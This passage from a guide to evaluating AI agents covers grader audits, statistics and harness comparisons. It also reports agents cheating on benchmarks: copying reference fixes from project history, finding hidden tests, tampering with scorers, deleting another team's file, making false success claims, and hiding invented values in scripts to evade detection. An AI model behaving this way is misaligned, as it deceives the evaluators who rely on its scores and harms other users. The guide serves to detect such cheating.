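4. Write several different correct solutions and several plausible wrong ones. For a text answer, the wrong ones should include a sentence that negates the right answer and a list of every possible answer. KernelBench, a test of programs for graphics processors, varied the numbers it fed to each program but never the shape of the data. Programs that would fail on other shapes passed, which raised measured correctness by about 31 percentage points.
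5. Run some agents and read samples of both their failures and their passes. Odd results are a good place to start. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

The fifth check takes the most work, but it can find faults that the builder didn't think to test for.

### What an audit of 150 failures found

Dong and colleagues read failed trajectories from OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by searching the open web. They randomly sampled 158 public trajectories across different agents and, in OSWorld, different applications. They used eight of these to settle the labelling rules, which left 150.

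GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each read every trajectory, including the screenshots, and labelled it a genuine failure, a false fail, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels: the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. Dong and colleagues used the people's label where both groups agreed, and a majority vote where they didn't. For the other 46 trajectories, they used the label the two models shared.

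They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates consistent with this sample, is 10.4% to 22.0%.

| Benchmark | Failures read | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
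| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena's graders rejected correct answers because of their wording, and OSWorld's rejected valid solutions that its builders hadn't foreseen. AssistantBench's tasks broke when a search engine stopped working or a CAPTCHA blocked the agent. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Five wrong verdicts out of 23 are consistent with a true error rate of about 10% to 42%, and none out of 24 is consistent with a rate of up to 14%.

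The result also depends on who does the labelling. On the 104 trajectories that both models and both groups of people labelled, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong and one group of people marked 20.2%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this disagreement. GPT-5.5 found 14 false fails with screenshots but only eight without, so an evaluator who may want to audit a run later should save the screenshots.

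The 122 genuine failures, sorted by earliest mistake, divide as follows:

| Kind of mistake | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not checking results, or not reacting to them | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning, including misread instructions | 43 | 35.2% |
| Carrying out a sound plan, such as clicking in the wrong place | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other, or impossible to tell | 14 | 11.5% |

In 36 of these attempts, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent in WorkArena clicked the same button 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". A simple program could flag such cases by comparing consecutive screenshots, but it might also flag agents waiting for a slow page. The causes are less certain than the verdicts. Cohen's $\kappa$, which measures the two models' agreement beyond chance (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.71 on verdicts but only 0.41 on causes.

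This audit covered 150 attempts, all of which the benchmarks had scored as failures, so it gives no information about false passes. Correcting only the wrongly failed attempts can raise an agent's score but can't lower it.

### Passes that agents did not earn

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) instead examined 3,810 passing trajectories from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They work at Scale AI, which makes SWE-Bench Pro.

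A program first searched each trajectory for warning signs, such as access to a project's later history. A model then judged whether the pass was legitimate, and a second judge tried to overturn that verdict. If the two disagreed, another model decided. Every pass counted as legitimate unless a judge found evidence against it.

Luo and colleagues call an unearned pass a *violation* only if the trajectory shows a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a real or intended effect on the grade. Many unearned passes don't meet this standard. For example, one agent wrote all seven tests a task asked for but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. The grader should have failed this work, but nothing suggests that the agent was trying to deceive the grader.

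The table gives the results for the original SWE-Bench Pro. Within each company's models, the comparison covers only tasks that the models passed.

| Model | Passed tasks | With a violation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% | 14.6–38.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% | 59.7–83.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% | 4.4–25.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 1.9% | 0.5–6.7% |
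| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% | 58.8–76.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 0–3.9% |

Violations were much rarer on the other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 12.8% of the tasks it passed, and every other model had them on less than 5%. The high rates on SWE-Bench Pro came mainly from agents that found the reference solution in the project's history.

These rates apply only to these particular runs, which differed in network access and in whether the project's history was available. Opus 4.7 made three attempts at each task and the other models made one, and a single violation was enough to count a task. A model that stops using a shortcut may also fail the task, which changes the set of passed tasks. This effect is small for the two Fable models, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 66.7% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

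Violations can reverse a ranking. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks it attempted and Fable 5.1 passed 36, but excluding the tasks with violations leaves Fable 5 with 13 passes and Fable 5.1 with 32. Fable 5 might have solved some of the excluded tasks without a shortcut, so 13 is not a fair estimate of its ability either. To find out, an evaluator has to remove the shortcut and run the agent again.

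The evidence that the judges were right is fairly weak. Two of the researchers labelled 39 trajectories separately and agreed on 31 when choosing between legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes. The judges matched the researchers on all 31, but this leaves out the eight hard cases where the researchers disagreed.

Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks. In one, they blocked the recorded route to a hidden test and confirmed that the old commands no longer worked. In one of seven new attempts, the agent then found another copy of the test in the same container. To check a repair, the evaluator therefore needs to run new attempts as well as retry the old shortcut. The new attempts serve to look for other routes and to confirm that an agent can still pass without cheating.

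### Whether a pass stands up to four checks

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, apply a stricter standard. They trust a recorded pass only if it meets four conditions:

- The benchmark's grader gives a pass again when it runs on the saved output.
- The values in the answer come from the agent's computations or from material it read.
- The agent's final message makes no seriously false claim about the result.
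- Five further runs of the task all end in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

Models label some of the evidence by a majority of three votes, and fixed rules turn the labels into a verdict.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, 19 of 84 passes met all four conditions (22.6%, interval 15.0% to 32.6%). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 76 of 180 passes met them (42.2%, interval 35.2% to 49.5%).

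Some of the remaining passes were correct. An agent may do a task correctly once and fail it the next time, and 68 of the 180 Terminal-Bench passes fell short on the repeated runs. This variation probably came from the agents rather than the graders, since the verdicts never changed when Sediqin and colleagues ran the graders of Agents' Last Exam five times on the same output. A pass also loses its trusted status if its grader can't run again offline, even if the original verdict was right.

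The condition on where the answer came from is the closest to a test for unearned passes. On Agents' Last Exam, one of Claude Opus 5's 22 recorded passes failed this condition, compared with ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. Sediqin and colleagues checked all of GPT-5.6 Sol's flagged runs by hand and confirmed every flag.

The test can still miss unearned answers. When the reference answer was planted in runs that the test had cleared, the test caught 36 of 38 cases in which the value had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 in which the agent's own code had written the value. An agent that puts an invented number into a script and runs it will usually escape detection.

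### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using.

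The table combines figures from Gray Swan with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
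| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to matter, but the difference between 4% and 60% is very unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator can't use these figures as false-pass rates for another benchmark, because cheating depends on the opportunities each task offers, but they are a good reason to read more of the passing runs from models with high cheating rates.

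Measured rates of cheating may also be too low. NIST, the US standards agency, used a tool to search transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each successful case it found. This removes false accusations but doesn't find the cases the tool missed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested its monitor on cases that people had already identified, and still treats its results as lower bounds.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

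Suppose that an evaluator knows how often the grader is wrong. Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate and $q$ the rate that the grader reports. Let $a$ be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that the grader passes, and $b$ the false-fail rate, the share of correct attempts that it fails. (For WebJudge, the same letters stood for shares of all attempts.)

The grader passes a share $1-b$ of the correct attempts and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, so:

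$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + p(1-a-b)$$

Solving for $p$ gives:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

With $q = 60\%$, $a = 5\%$ and $b = 15\%$, the true rate is:

$$p = \frac{0.60-0.05}{1-0.05-0.15} = \frac{0.55}{0.80} = 68.75\%$$

There are more false fails than false passes here, so the agent's true success rate $p$ is higher than its score. If $a + b$ were 1, the grader would pass correct and wrong attempts at the same rate, and no correction could recover $p$.

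Audits usually measure something other than $a$ and $b$. Dong and colleagues looked at attempts that had been marked as failures and found that 10.7% of them were actually successes, whereas $b$ is the share of correct attempts that the grader fails. These two rates can differ. In the example above, $b$ is 15%, but about 26% of the attempts that the grader fails are correct.

An evaluator who has read samples of both verdicts can use the results directly. If $f$ is the share of failures that were really correct and $g$ the share of passes that were really wrong, then:

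$$p = q(1-g) + (1-q)f$$

For the same example, $g$ is about 2.6% and $f$ about 25.8%, which again gives 68.75%. This calculation should exclude broken tasks, because nobody knows whether the agent would have completed them.

A single correction for all agents can't fix a wrong ranking. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for everyone, the formula moves and stretches the scores but leaves them in the same order. In practice the error rates differ. Suppose that agent X scores 60% and agent Y scores 64%, and that both have a false-fail rate of 15%. X rarely uses shortcuts, so its false-pass rate is 5%, while Y often does, and its rate is 40%:

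| | Reported score | Corrected with X's error rates | Corrected with the agent's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 60% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| Agent Y | 64% | 73.75% | 53.3% |

The shared correction widens Y's lead from four points to five, although Y is really 15 points behind. A gap in error rates this large is plausible, given the differences between models that Luo et al. and Sediqin et al. found.

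The evaluator should therefore read passes and failures from every agent in the comparison. Even if the evaluator reads $n$ passes and finds nothing wrong, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate is about $3.84/(n+3.84)$, or 11% for 30 passes and 4% for 100. If this uncertainty could change which of two agents has the higher corrected score, it's better to repair the grader and regrade the attempts than to rely on the formula.

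### Errors outside the grading rule

A leaderboard can be wrong even when its grading rule is sound. Liu, who found the general harness that went half ungraded, found three more faults by recalculating results from saved records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. None of the faults stopped the software, and the wrong numbers looked plausible.

Some reported costs were double the actual cost. The logging software recorded the same model call twice, once for the library that made the call and once for the program inside it that contacted the provider, and the leaderboard added both entries. Reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99.

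The fault affected only some runs, so it distorted cost comparisons. Every benchmark's page on the leaderboard now has a warning about this. On Online-Mind2Web, the Browser Use harness appeared to cost about six times as much as SeeAct's, but the true ratio could be as low as three.

The second fault put the grader's actions into the agents' records. TAU-bench's grader finds the correct final state of the database by carrying out the reference actions in the environment that the agent used. The environment added these to its list of actions, and the leaderboard saved the whole list as the agent's work. This affected 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete reference solution. The fault did not change the grades, but anyone who counts an agent's steps from these records, or trains a model on them, is partly using the grader's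 behaviour.

The third fault appeared when Liu graded old trajectories from τ²-bench with newer code. Even a correct and announced repair to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A change to the airline tasks altered 77 of 800 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. In the telecom tasks, the new code misread four files and rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools. The user's recorded actions therefore had no effect, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

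The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's maintainers confirmed its faults within five weeks and added warnings, but left the archived numbers unchanged. In early November 2026, the error with the telecom files was still unfixed.

Simple checks would have exposed all three. An evaluator can count each model call once and print the ratio between the two cost totals, where a ratio of exactly 2 is a clear warning of double counting. The log should label each action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's. Evaluators should report the grader's version with every score and, if they regrade old attempts, publish the verdicts that changed. The regrading software should stop if many replayed actions give different results from those on record.

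### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on 17 widely used benchmarks. The first part covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers *outcome validity*, which means that the grader passes every successful attempt and no others. The third covers reporting. They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found faults in the tasks of seven, faults in the grading of seven and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

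The checklist has items for at least 20 of the 23 wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues later found:

| Item in the checklist | Wrong verdicts it addresses |
|---|---|
| Accept every final state that a successful agent could reach | 8 in OSWorld |
| Accept different wordings of the right answer | 5 in WebArena |
| Freeze the environment and avoid websites that change | 5 in AssistantBench |
| Show with an automatic solution that the task is possible | 2 in OSWorld |

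The checklist also calls for keeping agents away from the solution, which would have prevented most of the violations on SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, let agents change its test files, so an agent could have scored 100% without completing a task. The CVE-Bench team used the checklist to find a similar weakness in its own cybersecurity benchmark. One grader looked for a certain command in a log without checking that the command had run, which inflated results by 32.5 percentage points.

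The checklist mostly concerns how to build a benchmark, but an evaluator also has to read the passing attempts of each new model, because a shortcut that one model hardly uses may become common with the next. The checklist doesn't cover the software that runs after the benchmark's release. Liu points out that a benchmark could meet every requirement on the checklist while its leaderboard counted costs twice or left half of the attempts ungraded.

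### When code, models or people should grade

Code is the best grader for a result the evaluator can define exactly, such as a record in a database or the behaviour of a program. It costs little to run, it gives the same verdict each time, and other people can inspect it. WorkArena's database checks, for example, gave no wrong verdicts in the audit of failures. Code becomes unreliable when correct answers can take many forms. The evaluator can sometimes solve this by asking for the answer in fixed fields, as WebArena Verified does.

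A model is better suited to judging an explanation, an image or the way an agent reached its result. The evaluator should first compare the model's verdicts with people's on attempts by every agent, as with WebJudge. These attempts should include some that contain false claims of success or text addressed to the judge. To be able to trace a wrong verdict to a particular label, the evaluator can also have the model label individual facts and let a fixed rule decide the grade, as Sediqin and colleagues do.

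People should settle cases that the other graders can't, and check a sample of the rest. Grading with two models from different companies can reduce this work, because people can focus on the attempts where the models disagree. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the two models disagreed on only about 11 of the 150 attempts. But two models can make the same mistake, so people should also read some of the attempts on which they agree.

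Human verdicts need checking as well. The two groups of people in that audit agreed on 85.6% of the attempts they both read, which included every attempt the models disagreed on. When a small test will inform a serious decision, such as whether an agent may issue refunds without approval, two people should grade every attempt separately from written rules. If they keep disagreeing about the same kind of case, the evaluator should clarify the rules, and perhaps the task's instructions, before running more agents.

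## Running agents under equal conditions and comparing their scores

Even with a sound grader, two scores are comparable only if the agents worked under the same conditions. The evaluator should set these conditions before the first run and publish them with the results.

| Setting | What to fix and publish |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version or release date, and the company or server that ran it |
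| Reasoning setting | The effort level or token limit for reasoning |
| Harness | The version, the prompts, and how it shortens a long history |
| Tools | Every tool that the agent could call, including web search |
| Budgets | Limits on steps, tokens, time and money, and what happens to unfinished work |
| Computing resources | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power, and how many attempts ran at once |
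| Network access | The addresses that the agent could reach while it worked |
| Retries | Which faults earn a new attempt, and which attempt counts |
| Missing results | Whether they count as failures, and how many there were |
| Grader | The version, and the name of the model if a model grades |

### Time limits, missing results and machines

An evaluation with a time limit needs a rule for grading unfinished work. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit in 78 of 642 runs. Dan and colleagues graded whatever code it had written by then, and 65 of the 78 passed. If they had counted all 78 as failures, Gemini would have scored about 85% instead of 94.9%.

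Some results go missing because a machine fails. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0% if the evaluator leaves out the 23 missing tasks and 66.8% if they count as failures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, advise deciding how to count missing results before the run and publishing the number of them next to the score.

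Computing resources can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the software shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends for the task. The success rate was six percentage points higher under the most generous setting, which had no limit, than under the strictest.

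Tripling the memory limit reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost four points because agents could use methods that had been impossible before. In a task on fitting a statistical model, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries, which uses up all the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

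On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher maximum, chosen so that agents score about the same at both levels. It also advises readers to doubt leads under three points unless they can confirm that the set-ups match.

A rule applied equally to every harness can still stop one of them from working. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cut off internet access, as SWE-Bench Pro V2 does, after DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of early attempts. But the harness OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, so Liu and Han had to install that program in advance. A short trial run of every harness under the final rules can catch such problems.

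### Four models in four harnesses

Zhang and colleagues measured how much results depend on the pairing of model and harness. They ran four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses, on six benchmarks that cover coding, terminal work, customer service, long planning tasks, office work over several simulated days, and producing files with a library of reusable skills. They left DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview out of the last two because it can't process images. Each agent attempted every task four times with the same permissions and limits. Including a stress test and two systems that ran in only one harness, the study produced 52,168 trajectories.

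The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on two of the benchmarks. The coding tasks are the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take a developer at least an hour. The planning tasks come from LOCA-Bench, where the agent has to bring several applications into an exact final state.

| Model and tasks | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
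| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, coding | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3, coding | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7, coding | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, coding | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, planning | 20.7 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 50.7 |
| MiniMax M3, planning | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2.7, planning | 8.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, planning | 8.7 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 |

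DeepSeek beats MiniMax on the coding tasks by 36.1% to 30.6% when both run in Codex CLI, but MiniMax wins by 62.8% to 32.2% when both run in OpenCode. MiniMax in Codex CLI has the highest score of all on the planning tasks, so Codex CLI isn't simply a bad harness for MiniMax.

A low score can come from wrong work or from runs that break down. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues use the *valid completion rate* (VCR), the share of attempts that end normally and leave a result that the grader can read, whether or not it is correct. With $N$ tasks, $R$ attempts at each, and $U_{i,r} = 1$ if attempt $r$ at task $i$ is valid and 0 if it isn't:

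$$\text{VCR} = \frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} U_{i,r}$$

MiniMax in Codex CLI scored 36.4 out of 100 on the skills benchmark. Just over a third of its attempts were valid, but those averaged about 95, so a developer should first look at how its runs end. Kimi in Codex CLI had the opposite problem on the office benchmark, where every attempt was valid but the average score was 12.0. In OpenCode, only 88% of the same model's attempts were valid, but it scored 70.4.

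The cause of Kimi's low office score is unclear. Zhang and colleagues found that 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI, where Kimi scored 11.9, contained a response in which the model planned an action but never issued it, compared with only 6.75% in Codex CLI. But the affected attempts scored barely lower than the others, so this fault explains little of the gap.

### Why the best harness depends on the model

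A weakness in a harness affects a model's score only if the model triggers it. For example, OpenCode does not continue a reply that reaches the output limit. Liu and Han found such cut-off replies with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses they tested. On harder tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of those harnesses.

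How a harness handles long histories can also affect scores. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context. The model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks, and 72 with a version of the harness that shortened old tool results and reacted to repeated or stalled work. A model with a much larger window would probably gain less.

If a pairing has no such problem, the harness may hardly affect the pass rate. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated runs unchanged to see how much scores vary on their own. On the same 45 coding tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. On a larger set of up to 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four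 models.

The only pairing that both studies tested was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, with similar results of 22.2% and 24.4%. The widest gaps in the table come from pairings that Liu and Han did not test, such as Kimi in Codex CLI. That pairing also had fewer valid completions on the coding tasks than the averages for its model and harness would predict. So before comparing models in a new harness, an evaluator should check each pairing's VCR and read a few of its failures.

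### A common harness or each model's own

Running every model in the same harness keeps the prompts and tools constant, which suits a comparison of models, but the harness may favour one of them. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points in another. Running each model in its developer's harness shows what a customer would get, but the result then can't be credited to the model alone. Epoch AI says that measuring the best current performance requires using products such as Claude Code, which makes the results somewhat harder to reproduce.

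Zhang and colleagues tested two models, each in its developer's own harness. GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI solved 65.6% of the coding attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness solved 70.6%, both more than any pairing in the table. The researchers did not run either model in another harness, so the results don't show how much the developers' harnesses helped.

Someone choosing between two products should test each one in its own harness. To compare the models themselves, it's better to run both in at least two shared harnesses and report the score for every combination of model and harness. If the winner changes between harnesses, the evaluator should say so and not name a better model. The evaluator also shouldn't tune a harness for one model and leave the other with the default settings.

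For evaluations whose budget allows only one common harness, OpenCode was the best compromise in Zhang and colleagues' study. They divided each harness's score from valid attempts by the best harness's score for the same model and benchmark. OpenCode averaged 87% of the best score, ahead of Pi CLI at 77%, and stayed first when they left out any one model or benchmark. The average covers only three models, so the result may not hold for other models.

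### What repeated attempts measure

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs by running 12 set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model choose the same words every time.

In one example, two runs on a Django task were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

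Let $p$ be the chance of success on each attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chances of at least one success in $k$ attempts and of $k$ successes in $k$ attempts are:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all}) = p^k$$

For an agent with an 80% chance of success and five attempts, this gives:

$$1-0.2^5 = 99.97\%, \qquad 0.8^5 = 32.8\%$$

Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that users expect to work every time. A programmer with good tests can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes, but a shop whose agent handles returns needs it to succeed with every customer.

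The 99.97% figure holds only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that agents often could not pick the correct attempt from among their own. Failed attempts must also do no damage, since retrying a product return might pay the refund twice.

Both formulas also assume that every task is equally hard. Bjarnason and colleagues found an average success rate of 63.5% for the model Devstral-2 in a small harness. The table compares the formulas' predictions for five attempts with the measured results:

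| | Calculated from the 63.5% average | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five | 99.4% | 76.2% |
| Five successes in five | 10.3% | 49.1% |

The agent passed some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever, so extra attempts changed less than the formulas predict. An evaluator should therefore calculate both measures for each task and then average them. If the agent passes a task in $x$ of $m$ attempts, the estimates for that task are:

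$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\binom{m-x}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad P(\text{all}) = \binom{x}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

$\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $m$. If an agent passes a task in eight of ten attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts. All 252 include at least one success, and 56 (22%) include only successes.

A single run can also give a misleading ranking. On one business software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 and then 0.70. Repeated runs also show which tasks an agent handles unreliably. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, 16 some of the time and one never.

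### How precise a score is

Suppose that an agent solves 400 of 500 tasks, and that the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters. The 95% interval for its success rate is:

$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.035$$

The true rate could therefore easily be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. With only 50 tasks, the margin would be 11 points either way. This formula works badly near 0% and 100%, where a Wilson interval is better. For Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 98.4% to 99.8%.

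More attempts at the same tasks can't replace more tasks. If an agent always solves the same 400 tasks and always fails the other 100, running it four more times adds no information about its success on new tasks. An evaluator who treated the resulting 2,500 attempts as 2,500 different tasks would report a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.5. Averaging the attempts at each task first, then calculating the interval from the 500 averages, avoids this mistake.

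Repeated runs are more useful for testing whether a new version of an agent is better on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain requires nine runs of each version, and the same chance of detecting a one-point gain requires 36.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If agent A solves 400 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 380 of the same 500, the four-point difference may not be due to chance, even though their separate intervals, 76.5% to 83.5% and 72.3% to 79.7%, overlap. Some tasks are easy for both agents and some are too hard for both. A *paired comparison* removes this shared difficulty by looking only at the tasks that only one agent solved.

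Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only A solved, $c$ the number that only B solved, and $n$ the number of tasks. The difference and its approximate 95% interval are:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b = 35$ and $c = 15$, A leads by 4.0 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 6.7, so A is very likely better on tasks like these. If $b = 110$ and $c = 90$, the lead is still 4.0 points, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5 and B could be better. The leaderboard totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart unless the evaluator publishes the result for each task.

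In SWE-Bench Pro V2, for example, Kimi K3 scored 1.6 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Pi, and 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi. In the first comparison, 20 tasks favoured mini-SWE-agent and 10 favoured Pi. In the second, 17 favoured OpenCode and 6 favoured Pi. If the harnesses in each pair were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the first would occur by chance 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second 3% of the time. Even the second result is weak evidence of a difference, because Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons, and one value this low among nine could easily be luck.

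Small benchmarks can reliably detect only large differences. Liu and Han estimate that with 45 tasks, a comparison of two harnesses would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a five-point difference about 80% of the time. Evaluators can make this estimate before a run and add tasks if they would be likely to miss the smallest difference that matters.

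### Tiers instead of ranks

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, apply paired comparisons to whole leaderboards and group the agents into *tiers*. Going down the ranking, they start a new tier when an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current tier, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified form a single tier. Their scores span 3.6 points, with at most 1.4 points between neighbours, while the test can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more.

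Errors in the benchmark's tests are also larger than these gaps. Dong and colleagues rescored the top 30 agents using results from stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes. This reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents with different scores, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise. The stricter tests did narrow the leading group from 23 of the 30 agents to five.

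How many agents fall in a tier depends on the rule used to group them. Liu and colleagues analysed the same leaderboard about a month earlier and put eight of its top 30 agents in the first tier, or 19 after correcting for the number of comparisons. A report should state the rule it used, and readers shouldn't assume that agents in the same tier are equally good, because the benchmark may be too small to separate them.

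Leading agents are hard to separate partly because they solve many of the same tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten agents all solved the same 285 of 500 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 could distinguish any of them. Dropping tasks on which agents agree widens the gaps between scores but adds no evidence. When the researchers kept only the 209 tasks that separated the top 20, the spread of the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the paired test still could not separate any two agents adjacent in the ranking.

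### Scoring results above the reference

Pass or fail also hides differences between successful results. If a task is to speed up a database query, an agent that makes it ten times faster may get the same point as one that barely meets the target. Dong and colleagues propose a graded score for tasks like this. Let $J$ be the measured quantity, where higher is better, $J_{\text{base}}$ its value at a baseline, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ its value for a strong human or expert solution. $G$ is 1 if the result passes the basic checks and 0 if it doesn't. The score is:

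$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

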